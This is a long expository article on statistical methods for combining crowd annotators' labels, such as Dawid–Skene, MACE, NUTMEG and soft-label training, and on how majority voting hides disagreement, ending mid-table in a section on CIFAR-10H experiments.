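Without expert labels, neither the true labels nor each annotator's error rates are known, but either could be used to work out the other. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. Its example is patient records, where doctors' answers can differ and nobody knows the patient's true response.

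Their latent-truth model has three unknowns:

- zᵢ, the hidden true label of item i;
- πₖ, the share of items whose true label is k;
- θⱼ(k, l), the probability that annotator j gives the label l to an item whose true label is k. For each annotator these probabilities form an error table, also called a confusion matrix.

The first step uses the current error tables to estimate the true labels. If yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave item i, then

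P(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, yᵢ₁) × θ₂(k, yᵢ₂) × …

with one factor for each annotator who labelled the item. Dividing by the total over all possible labels makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The second step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error tables:

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of P(zᵢ = k) over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of P(zᵢ = k) over all items that j labelled)

The new πₖ is the average of P(zᵢ = k) over all items. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation, or EM, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

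A small example shows how the method deals with a random annotator. Annotators A, B and C label 100 comments. A and B both call 40 of them toxic, both call another 40 harmless, and disagree on the remaining 20. C flips a coin for every comment, and the coin comes up "toxic" for exactly half of the comments in each group.

Majority voting supplies the first guess. A and B disagree on 20 comments, so C's coin flips decide the majority label for those. C therefore matches the majority on 60 of the 100 comments, which makes C look better than chance. The alternating steps then remove this advantage.

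| Round | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C | Probability "toxic" when A and C say toxic and B does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 89% | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 89% | 51% | 51% |
| Final | 89% | 50% | 50% |

In round 1, each disputed comment that C called toxic counts as only 0.6 of a toxic comment, so C gets partial credit for it and C's estimated accuracy drops. By the end, C's vote has no weight. The method leaves the 20 disputed comments undecided, whereas majority voting would have recorded the result of a coin toss as the truth.

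The starting point matters because the model would fit the data equally well if "toxic" and "not toxic" were swapped in the hidden labels and in every error table. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, deal with this symmetry by starting from the majority vote, which assumes that most annotators are better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators deliberately answer wrongly, the model cannot tell which answers are true.

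A few trusted labels can instead provide the starting estimates of each annotator's errors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the answers of two language-model classifiers, and took the starting error tables from 400 human labels. Trusted labels are valuable when there are only two annotators, because a disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong.

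### What the model does to a consistent minority

In the four-comment example, everyone calls comment 1 toxic and comment 4 harmless, while only annotators 4 and 5 call comments 2 and 3 toxic. The majority labels make comment 1 toxic and the other three harmless. Taking those labels as the first guess gives these error rates:

| Annotators | Toxic comments recognised | Non-toxic comments recognised |
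|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

The next step recalculates the labels. If comment 2 were toxic, annotators 1 to 3 would all have missed a toxic comment, which has zero probability in their error tables. The probability that comment 2 is toxic is therefore zero, as it is for comment 3. The labels haven't changed, so the procedure stops.

Tiny datasets can produce zeros in the error tables, so practitioners often add a small imaginary count to each cell. Adding one label to each cell here raises the probability that comment 2 is toxic to about 3% after the first round and about 4% at the end, which doesn't change the conclusion.

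That conclusion is sensible if comment 2 is objectively harmless. But if annotators 4 and 5 apply a stricter idea of toxicity, the model has treated a consistent view as incompetence and assigned high confidence to the label they reject.

More data of the same kind does not help. With 400 comments in the same proportions, annotators 4 and 5 still recognise only one non-toxic comment in three. The standard error of that figure falls from 0.27 to 0.027, so the project would only be more certain that they perform poorly.

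Another possible explanation is that comments 2 and 3 are toxic and annotators 1 to 3 miss two out of three toxic comments. The procedure would also stop at this explanation if it started there. But the majority's explanation makes the observed labels 6.75 times as probable, because it attributes errors to only two annotators instead of three. With 400 comments, the factor is 6.75¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁸³. Hiring more annotators with the same three-to-two split would also increase it.

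The data contain a sign that something is wrong. The model assumes that annotators err independently once an item's true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as its key assumption. If annotators 4 and 5 each called two-thirds of harmless comments toxic at random, they would agree on only five-ninths of them. They agree on all of them, which could not be luck across 400 comments. But the model has no parameter for a standard that two people share, so it cannot use this evidence.

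A project can look for it separately by checking whether annotators with poor estimated accuracy agree with each other more often than their error tables predict. Like kappa, though, this check does not show whether the annotators share a view or a misreading.

### Refinements to the basic model

Later models mostly keep the single hidden label and change how they describe the annotators or the items.

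**Careless annotators.** *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced MACE, a model for detecting crowd workers who click quickly to earn more. It gives each annotator a probability of trying. It assumes that an annotator who tries always gives the true label, and that one who does not try picks a label out of habit, regardless of the item. MACE needs fewer parameters than Dawid and Skene's model when there are many categories. For a task with four categories, it needs four per annotator instead of twelve.

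Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that real people who try are not always right. MACE's assumption that they are is least fair to annotators who sincerely disagree with the majority. If MACE were fitted to the four comments with the majority labels as the truth and no prior assumptions about annotators, it would model annotators 4 and 5 as trying a third of the time and otherwise clicking "toxic" regardless of the comment.

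**Item difficulty.** Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Models from educational testing add a difficulty for each item. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct label is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An annotator with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of being right on an item with a difficulty of −1, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. A related model called GLAD multiplies ability by a measure of how easy the item is. As items get harder, everyone's accuracy approaches 50% but never crosses it, so GLAD cannot represent a trick question that misleads most competent people.

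A model that includes item difficulty can attribute a split vote to a hard item instead of to bad annotators. But it still assumes that at least one annotator was wrong. It would treat comments 2 and 3 as difficult comments with a correct answer, when they may be easy to understand but open to dispute.

**Annotators with few labels.** An annotator's error table for four categories has twelve free numbers. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) analysed the Phrase Detectives data, in which the median annotator had labelled only 13 items. Estimating a separate table for each person then gives unreliable estimates, but using the same table for everyone ignores real differences in skill.

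Partial pooling draws each annotator's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when that person has fewer labels. In a simplified version, the group average counts as much as ten of the annotator's own labels. If the average accuracy is 80%, someone who got one item right out of four receives an estimate of (1 + 8) / 14, or 64%. Someone who got 100 right out of 400 receives 26%. The full model estimates the strength of the pull from the data, and the pull is weaker when annotators differ a great deal. Partial pooling keeps newcomers from being judged on a handful of labels, but it does very little for a dissenter who has labelled hundreds of items.

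**Items with few labels.** The models so far look only at labels and ignore what the items contain, so they can do little for an item that one person has labelled. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, add a classifier trained on the items themselves. The combined probability is a weighted average of the classifier's prediction and the annotators' labels:

P = (w_M × p_M + Σ wⱼ × pⱼ) / (w_M + Σ wⱼ)

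Here p_M is the classifier's probability for a label and w_M is its weight. Each annotator's label becomes a prediction pⱼ, in which the probability of the chosen answer is the average rate at which annotators match the majority. Suppose that rate is 80%, the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 with a weight of 1, and the only annotator says "not toxic" with a weight of 0.5. The annotator's label then gives "toxic" a probability of 0.2, and the combined probability of "toxic" is (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or 67%.

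CROWDLAB needs no repeated rounds, and Goh and colleagues found that it estimated labels and annotator quality better than Dawid and Skene's model or GLAD on image data. But an annotator's weight depends on how often they agree with others who labelled the same items. In the four-comment example, the agreement rate is 75% for annotators 1 to 3 and 63% for annotators 4 and 5, so CROWDLAB gives the minority less weight. Goh and colleagues also trained their classifier on majority labels, so it can predict the majority's view even on comments that few people have seen.

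### How much aggregation improves the labels

In an early study, *Cheap and Fast*, Snow and colleagues collected 21,690 labels on five tasks for $25.82, with ten workers labelling each item. When workers rated the emotion in headlines, an average of four were needed to match one expert, though for fear even ten were not enough. On 177 uses of the word "president", the majority label differed from the expert label only once. In that case the expert label was wrong, and nine of the ten workers had voted against it.

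Paun and colleagues compared the main models on three of those tasks and on Phrase Detectives. The table shows how often each method's label matched the reference label.

| Method | Entailment (800 items) | Event order (462) | Word sense (177) | Phrase Detectives (5,892) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| One error table for everyone | 89% | 94% | 99% | 87% |
| Dawid–Skene | 92% | 94% | 99% | 94% |
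| MACE | 93% | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| Dawid–Skene with partial pooling | 93% | 94% | 99% | 89% |

The choice of method made no difference on two of the four datasets. The largest gain was on Phrase Detectives, an online game whose players varied widely in skill. Dawid and Skene's model cut the error rate there from 12% to 6%.

Some of the players had confessed to spamming. The error tables show that one of them labelled nearly every phrase as a new entity in the text. That is the right answer for most phrases, so the median accuracy of these spammers was still 55%, and a check on accuracy alone might not have caught them. But because this player gave the same answer whatever the truth was, the label cancelled out of the calculation, as C's coin toss did.

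Partial pooling did badly on the same data. Paun and colleagues explain that a few skilled players had produced most of the labels and many weaker players had produced the rest. The model assumed one population with one average, which described neither group well. Paun and colleagues suggest using a separate average for each group. On two of the other datasets, partial pooling predicted held-out labels better than the separate error tables did, so it remains a good choice when annotators have similar backgrounds.

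Other comparisons broadly agree that modelling annotators helps, though no method is always best. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) cites three earlier benchmarks in which Dawid and Skene's model was among the best across datasets. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), the most accurate methods in most cases were MACE and a version of Dawid and Skene's model that uses a single accuracy figure per annotator, which suits small datasets. The paper also suggests that item difficulty matters less than annotators' skill, because items in one batch tend to be about equally hard. Wullschleger and colleagues tested models that account for item difficulty on six datasets and found them more stable than most alternatives, but not always the best.

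Few dataset builders use any of these methods. Klie and colleagues' review of 591 papers, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, found only two that used Dawid and Skene's model and one that used MACE, and then only to filter out spammers. The benchmarks suggest that projects with uniformly good annotators lose little by not using these methods.

All these accuracy figures are calculated against reference labels, usually from experts. They measure how well a method recovers the experts' answer, but they can't be used to tell whether a question has only one right answer.

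### A separate answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) loosens the assumption of one truth by giving each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. It keeps MACE's distinction between trying and not trying, and annotators who try give their own group's true label. If annotators 1 to 3 form one group and 4 and 5 another, comments 2 and 3 are harmless for the first group and toxic for the second, and all five annotators appear fully competent.

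The project has to supply the groups. If it sorted annotators by age and this grouped annotator 3 with annotators 4 and 5, annotator 3 would count as the unreliable one. NUTMEG assumes a single truth within each group rather than across the whole crowd.

Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true opinion. They created 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of random answers from 0% to 25%.

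Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two other methods recovered the majority group's labels well, but became less accurate for the minority as the groups diverged. These methods choose one label per item, which cannot be right for two groups that hold opposite views. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups, though it was less accurate for the minority. Its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Researchers who relied on MACE could therefore mistake good annotators who disagreed for poor ones.

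NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. A small difference in its output is therefore weak evidence that two groups differ.

A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with the groups disagreeing on 20% of items. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views, compared with 80% from assigning the majority's true label to everyone. When the minority made up 10%, reaching the same 92% took more than 15 labels per item. If five annotators were chosen at random for each item, 59% of items would have none from a group that small. Ivey and colleagues advise projects to make sure each group labels enough items, which costs less than adding labels at random.

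These simulations favour NUTMEG because they are built on its assumptions that the groups are known and that annotators within each group fully agree, apart from random answers. The third experiment used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' age, gender, race and education. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on the combined labels and tested how closely the predictions matched the ratings of new annotators from each group.

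For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority labels, MACE's labels or the original ones. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant. The researchers think the groups did not differ systematically in how they rated offensiveness. They read the examples and found many that people of any background could disagree about, such as encouragement that contains vulgar language. NUTMEG can preserve a difference of view only if it is a difference between the recorded groups.

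### When a single label is the right product

A single label is appropriate when the question has an answer that does not depend on which annotators were hired. That answer may be a fact about the world, such as the order of two events, or the correct application of a written rule that someone has the authority to set. The project has to establish that such an answer exists before running any of the models, because they assume it does and will produce a confident label even if it doesn't. If a written rule does not cover an item, whoever set the rule has to decide what it should be, since that can't be worked out from error rates.

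Like majority voting, the models need annotators who are mostly right and do not share errors. Experts can test this by labelling a random sample that includes items on which the annotators were unanimous. Without those items, the experts would miss the errors that the annotators all made.

If annotators are about equally skilled, a majority vote is usually enough. When skill varies, Dawid and Skene's model or MACE is worth the small extra effort if annotators have labelled enough of the same items to be compared. Partial pooling helps when many people have labelled only a few items each, and CROWDLAB helps when many items have only one label.

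Even when there is one right answer, a project should keep the probability that the model gives each label. On the entailment data, Hovy and colleagues raised MACE's accuracy from 93% to at least 95% by leaving out the 10% of items with the least certain labels. A project building a test set could instead send those items to an expert, which would keep the hard cases in the test.

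## What a single label discards

When annotators differ in judgement, a dataset with one label per item doesn't show how strongly they agreed or who disagreed. Similar items can also get different labels, and classifiers can look better than they are.

### How strongly people agreed

In the four-comment example, comments 2 and 4 get the same majority label, although annotators split 3–2 on comment 2 and agreed 5–0 on comment 4. Training then rewards a model for treating them alike. If the model gives comment 2 a 40% probability of being toxic, which matches the share of annotators who called it toxic, its loss is 0.51. Lowering the probability to 10% cuts the loss to 0.11.

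Split votes are common in data on offensive language. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". These are the 107,620 comments mentioned earlier. Each received five ratings, and for 85% of the comments those ratings were not all the same.

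That figure would be lower for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose more of the kind that had divided people in a pilot study. It also includes small differences, such as one person choosing "slightly toxic" and the rest "not at all toxic". Only 7.5% of comments had a variance of 3 or more. The maximum is 4.8, when three people choose one end of the scale and two choose the other. But nearly all the unanimous comments were ones that raters judged "not at all toxic". That was the median rating for 53% of comments, and all five raters agreed on 28% of those. Even when all five found a comment toxic, they chose the same set of reasons, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

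The loss also shows up in what models learn. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched those labels on 69% of the test posts overall, but on 80% of the unanimous posts and only 58% of the disputed ones.

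When two annotators outvote a third, the three match the majority label only 67% of the time on average, which explains part of the gap and makes 58% less poor than it looks. The classifier's confidence is more worrying. Its training labels didn't record which posts had divided annotators, and when it was wrong about posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", it gave its wrong answer an average probability of 0.71.

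Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether such splits were mistakes. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% agreed on more than half of the words that either had highlighted, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap is evidence against careless reading, but two people who understood the definition of hate speech differently would produce the same pattern. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers could not separate differences in values from other causes.

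### Whether similar comments get the same label

Suppose that 40% of people find a certain phrase toxic and the rest do not, and that nobody ever changes their mind. A project shows each comment containing the phrase to a different panel of three. A panel labels the phrase toxic if at least two of its members find it so:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352

The dataset therefore labels the phrase toxic in 35% of the comments and harmless in the other 65%. The chance that two panels give it different labels is 2 × 0.352 × 0.648, or 46%. Two individual annotators would differ 48% of the time, so voting has hardly made the labels more consistent.

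| People who find the phrase toxic | Panels of three that label it toxic | Chance that two panels differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 34% |
| 40% | 35% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier would treat these conflicting labels as random errors, although every annotator was consistent. The labels conflict because different people happened to be on each panel. Annotator-level labels would show an analyst that the same people always object to the phrase, which no analysis can recover from the majority labels alone.

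The table also shows that voting distorts the shares. A classifier that learns the majority labels as well as possible will give the phrase a 35% probability of being toxic when 40% of people find it toxic, and 10% when 20% do. These probabilities are how often a panel of three would vote "toxic", which is always further from 50% than the share of people who find the phrase toxic.

Larger panels make the labels more consistent but increase this distortion. With eleven annotators, a panel would label the 40% phrase toxic only 25% of the time, and two panels would disagree about it 37% of the time. With 100 annotators, a panel would label it toxic 2% of the time, as calculated earlier, and the dataset would contain almost no sign that 40% of people object.

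Where answers can be checked, small panels are much more consistent. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes a test in which crowd workers voted on whether image descriptions, and answers to questions about the images, were true. Six months later, three new workers voted on 15,000 of these items, and their majority vote matched the original decision 99.3% of the time.

### Whose judgement the label records

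If the same people are outvoted on item after item, the dataset represents them poorly. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how often this happens in eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same items.

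For joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, kappa between the annotator's labels and the majority label was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. It was similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who labelled sentiment. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label, and the items had only about four labels each. But some of the annotators with low agreement may have worked carelessly.

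Prabhakaran and colleagues used the sentiment dataset, which records annotators' backgrounds, to test whether the majority label matched some groups' judgments less well than others'. Average agreement with the majority label (kappa) was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences between moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) were not significant, nor was the difference between men and women.

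The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Many Black annotators agreed with the majority label more than the average White annotator did. The overall test for race had a p-value of 0.02, which would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.017 that researchers often use when they run three tests, as this study did. The study also left out groups with fewer than 50 members, including the two Middle Eastern annotators and the one non-binary annotator, so its results don't cover the people whose labels a majority vote is most likely to override.

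On this evidence, Prabhakaran and colleagues made three recommendations to people who release datasets:

- publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether and how to combine them;
- include annotators' social and demographic backgrounds where this can be done responsibly;
- document how the project recruited and selected annotators, how it assigned items to them, and what it did to make the group diverse.

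Some datasets publish the share of annotators who chose each label. This distinguishes a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote, but does not record who dissented.

A majority vote can also make some kinds of content rarer in the data. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined a dataset that sorts sexist posts into 11 categories, with three annotators per post. Five of the categories are harder to spot, such as backhanded compliments and support for mistreating individual women. They made up 11% of the labels chosen by majority vote and 12% of those chosen by experts, but 26% when the researchers took the label that the fewest annotators had chosen. This happens because a majority vote needs at least two of the three annotators to recognise the category. If each independently has a 20% chance of recognising a backhanded compliment,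 at least two will do so only 10% of the time.

Models trained on majority labels can make these categories even rarer. Condescending explanations made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the test data, but two such models predicted that category for only 0.15% of posts. Models often underpredict rare categories, so voting is not the only cause.

Using the least popular label would not solve the problem. In a sample of 100 disputed posts from a second sexism dataset, Pandya and colleagues judged that 69% of the disagreements were valid differences of opinion and the rest were noise. They counted a disagreement as valid if a reason could justify the minority label, which is a generous standard. They make no claim about who the dissenters were, and annotators who are outvoted need not belong to a social minority.

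*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted readable rules to the safety labels of different demographic groups. For most groups, the rules identified items that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The rules captured less of the disagreement for women, White people, Generation Z and people with degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories and whose views were already closer to the majority vote. The rules could only make an item look less safe, so the method could not find items that a group considered safer than the majority did.

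### How well a classifier really does

Combining the labels in a test set hides disagreement from the people judging the model. In the four-comment example, a classifier that predicts every majority label has an accuracy of 100% against the combined labels, but only 80% against the individual labels, where it matches 16 of 20. The second figure is closer to what users would experience, but it also counts annotators' slips as the classifier's errors. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for removing the slips while keeping the differences of opinion.

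The four-step method is meant to find each annotator's primary label, the one they would give most often if they could judge the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

**Estimate how often people depart from their primary label.** Call this probability p. If someone labels the same item twice, the two labels differ when exactly one of them is a departure. For a yes-or-no question, the rate of self-disagreement is therefore r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

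p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which individual annotators had labelled about 100,000 comments more than once. They grouped comments by how divided the annotators were and estimated p for each group. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18.

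**Correct the shares.** If a share s of annotators called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

If six out of ten votes are "toxic", the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.36), or about 65%. The correction always increases the majority's share. If the minority's share is smaller than p, the method attributes all the dissent to inconsistency and treats the annotators as unanimous.

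The method builds a new test set by drawing labels for each comment at random, in proportion to the corrected shares. Gordon and colleagues recommend drawing at least ten labels per comment.

**Score the classifier.** The classifier still makes one prediction per comment, but the score compares it with all ten labels.

The best published model for the Jigsaw data had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against the combined labels. Gordon and colleagues also scored a hypothetical classifier that always predicts each comment's majority label. Its ROC AUC is 1.0 by the usual method and 0.73 by theirs. The published figures of 0.95 and 0.73 therefore come from different classifiers, but the score of a real model that the researchers trained fell almost as much as the hypothetical one's, from 0.97 to 0.73.

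The score falls so far because many "toxic" labels belong to comments that most people considered harmless. The imaginary classifier matches only 49% of the individual "toxic" labels, but 97% of the "not toxic" ones. For a classifier that answers only yes or no, ROC AUC is the average of these two figures, 0.73. Correcting for inconsistency raised the score only from 0.70 to 0.73, so by this estimate most of the fall comes from lasting differences between people.

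Gordon and colleagues describe such results as the highest that any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which also rises when a model ranks disputed comments above harmless ones. In the four-comment example, predicting the majority label gives a ROC AUC of 0.78 against the individual labels, while predicting the share of annotators who chose "toxic" gives 0.88. The 0.73 figure is best read as the limit for a system that outputs only yes or no.

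The size of the fall depends on the task. In every row below, the classifier predicts the majority label and would score perfectly by the usual method.

| Task | Measure | Scored against individual labels | After removing inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
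| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The usual score is almost right for word meanings and about nine points too high for photographs. The error is much larger when the question itself is contested.

The estimates assume that departures from the primary label are independent and random, that every other answer is equally likely, and that one rate applies to all comments with a similar level of disagreement. They also assume that opinions stay the same during the project. If annotators remember their first answer when they see an item again, p will be too low and the method will overestimate how much disagreement is lasting. Like any method that relies on repeated items, it also counts a persistent misunderstanding as an opinion.

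The credibility dataset had no repeated labels, so the researchers estimated p with a technique from recommender systems that predicts a person's labels from those of people who label similarly. They counted its errors as inconsistency, which can misclassify a steady opinion that few others share. On the toxicity data, this technique gave a score of 0.81 instead of 0.73, so the 62.6% for credibility may be too high.

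The researchers checked their method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction moved ROC AUC 35.5% closer to the value calculated from those primary labels, and accuracy 27.4% closer, so most of the error remained.

### Whether majority voting discriminates

In a literature review, Munir and colleagues call majority voting a "primary site of demographic discrimination" and write that it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. They made no new measurements of this, so the claim depends on the works they cite. They cite 17 for the charge of discrimination, including studies of annotators' demographics but also papers on audio labelling and machine translation. They also write that accuracy falls for marginalised users when a project averages out their views, and cite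 *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. That paper reported scores for all annotators together and did not compare groups.

The measurements described above support part of the claim. In one dataset, Black annotators' labels matched the majority slightly less often than White annotators', but men's and women's did not differ significantly. Kumar and colleagues also found no significant gender difference in how readily people called a comment toxic. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority raised the odds of calling a comment toxic by a factor of 1.13, other things being equal. The factor was 1.64 for LGBTQ+ people, 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content and 1.84 for people who considered religion very important. The people a vote overrides are therefore not always the ones the review describes.

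The criticism that labels reflect a Western perspective is mainly about who was recruited, and combining labels differently cannot add the views of people who were never asked. All of Kumar and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, so keeping every one of their labels would still give an American view of toxicity.

Majority voting can make a group's views rarer in the labels than the group is among annotators, even if no one is prejudiced. Suppose a group makes up 20% of annotators and only its members find a certain comment toxic. A randomly drawn panel of three will label the comment toxic 10% of the time, a panel of five 6% and a panel of eleven 1%.

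*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proves that majority voting can amplify bias between groups when few people label each item, and that its results approach those of the true labels as the number of annotators grows. The proof assumes that true labels exist and that annotators are accurate enough to find them. If groups hold different standards instead, adding annotators only makes it more certain that the label will reflect the larger group's standard.

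The review's criticism of measurement also goes too far. It calls standard scores such as F1 and ROC AUC "metric hallucinations", but the correction for word meanings was only 0.3 points. It also argues that projects can reach high agreement only by removing dissenting annotators or labels, but in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 and no one was removed.

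Measuring disagreement can show which group a vote overrides, but whether that group has suffered discrimination is partly a moral question. It depends on whether the group had a special claim to decide, for instance because the comments were about its members. *Reclaiming the Loop* (Munir, 2026) proposes matching annotators' identities to the content they judge and considering their reasons when combining labels.

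### When a system has to make one decision

Defenders of a single label can reply that a deployed system often has to choose. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, and YouTube either lets a video earn advertising money or does not. Gordon and colleagues similarly argue that even if a model perfectly predicts what share of people would give each answer, the decision that follows will displease someone. Gordon said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) that the question is whom to make unhappy.

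A system does need one output, but that doesn't mean its training data need one label per item. A majority vote fixes the cut-off at 50% before anyone knows what the system is for. If leaving a toxic comment up does twice as much harm as removing a harmless one, a website should remove any comment that more than a third of people find toxic. That would include comment 2, which 40% of the annotators called toxic but the majority vote labels harmless. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a low cut-off may suit a live stream where no sexism is tolerated, while a large social network may prefer to act only when most of its users agree.

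Someone who labels a comment toxic may not want it removed. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 30% of participants said they would never remove a comment from a platform, and about one in ten of those had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A website that keeps the separate labels can choose a cut-off for its own purpose and change it later without asking the annotators again.

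## Training on the share of annotators behind each answer

The simplest way to train on more than the majority label is to use the soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer. For comment 2 in the earlier example, the target becomes 40% "toxic" and 60% "not toxic". The model still makes one prediction per comment and can still be trained with cross-entropy loss.

### Why separate labels and shares give the same loss

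A project could instead list comment 2 five times in the training data, twice as toxic and three times as not toxic. This looks like a different method, but it trains the model in almost the same way. Suppose that n annotators label an item, nₖ of them choose answer k, and the model gives that answer a probability of q(k). Adding up the loss over all n labels gives

−Σⱼ log q(yⱼ) = −Σₖ nₖ log q(k) = n × [−Σₖ sₖ log q(k)]

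where yⱼ is annotator j's label and sₖ = nₖ/n is the share who chose answer k. The first step groups identical labels, which all have the same loss because the model is not told who gave them. The second step writes each count as n times the share. The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy against the soft label.

If the model gives comment 2 a 40% probability of being toxic, each of the two "toxic" labels has a loss of 0.92 and each of the three others a loss of 0.51. The total is 3.37, an average of 0.67 per label. No other prediction gives a lower loss, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the shares of annotators behind each answer. Lowering the prediction to 10% raises the average loss to 0.98, whereas the same change cut the loss from 0.51 to 0.11 when the target was the majority label.

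Because of the factor n, items with more labels count for more when a project lists every label separately. For example, in the Twitter part-of-speech dataset that Uma and colleagues describe, most words have five labels, but 946 have far more, probably because they were part of a tutorial. Those words make up about 7% of the dataset but, based on the published averages, have about 70% of its labels. Dividing each item's loss by its number of labels removes this imbalance.

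Training on shares also avoids the distortion described earlier, in which only 35% of three-person panels label a phrase toxic when 40% of people find it toxic. The average share across those panels is still 40%, so the model learns the right figure if it treats the comments alike.

But keeping the labels separate does not by itself preserve each annotator's perspective. If annotators 1 and 2, rather than 4 and 5, had called comment 3 toxic, the loss would be the same for every possible prediction.

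### Images that are hard to recognise

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of soft labels in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 labels, about 51 per image, for 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and ship. To check attention, they showed an obvious image after every 20 items and excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

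They trained eight kinds of neural network on 9,000 of the images at a time, once with the official labels and once with the shares. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was 83.5% with official labels and 84.5% with shares. On a harder set, where gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The loss against the official labels changed proportionally more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. Much of the benefit was in the networks' confidence. Training on shares made them far less confident on the images they got wrong and only slightly less confident on those they got right.

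The researchers also tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image's pixels designed to cause a mistake. They first trained the networks on the usual CIFAR-10 data, then trained them further with either official labels or shares. After a simple one-step attack, average accuracy was about 25% with shares and 21% with official labels, although two of the eight networks did worse with shares. A stronger attack that adjusts the image repeatedly reduced accuracy to 1% with shares and 0% with official labels, so training on shares gave almost no protection against it.

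Some of the benefit remained when the researchers averaged the shares within each category, so that every image of a cat had the same soft label. The table shows the loss for two of the networks on a set of new images with official labels.

| Further training | VGG | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|
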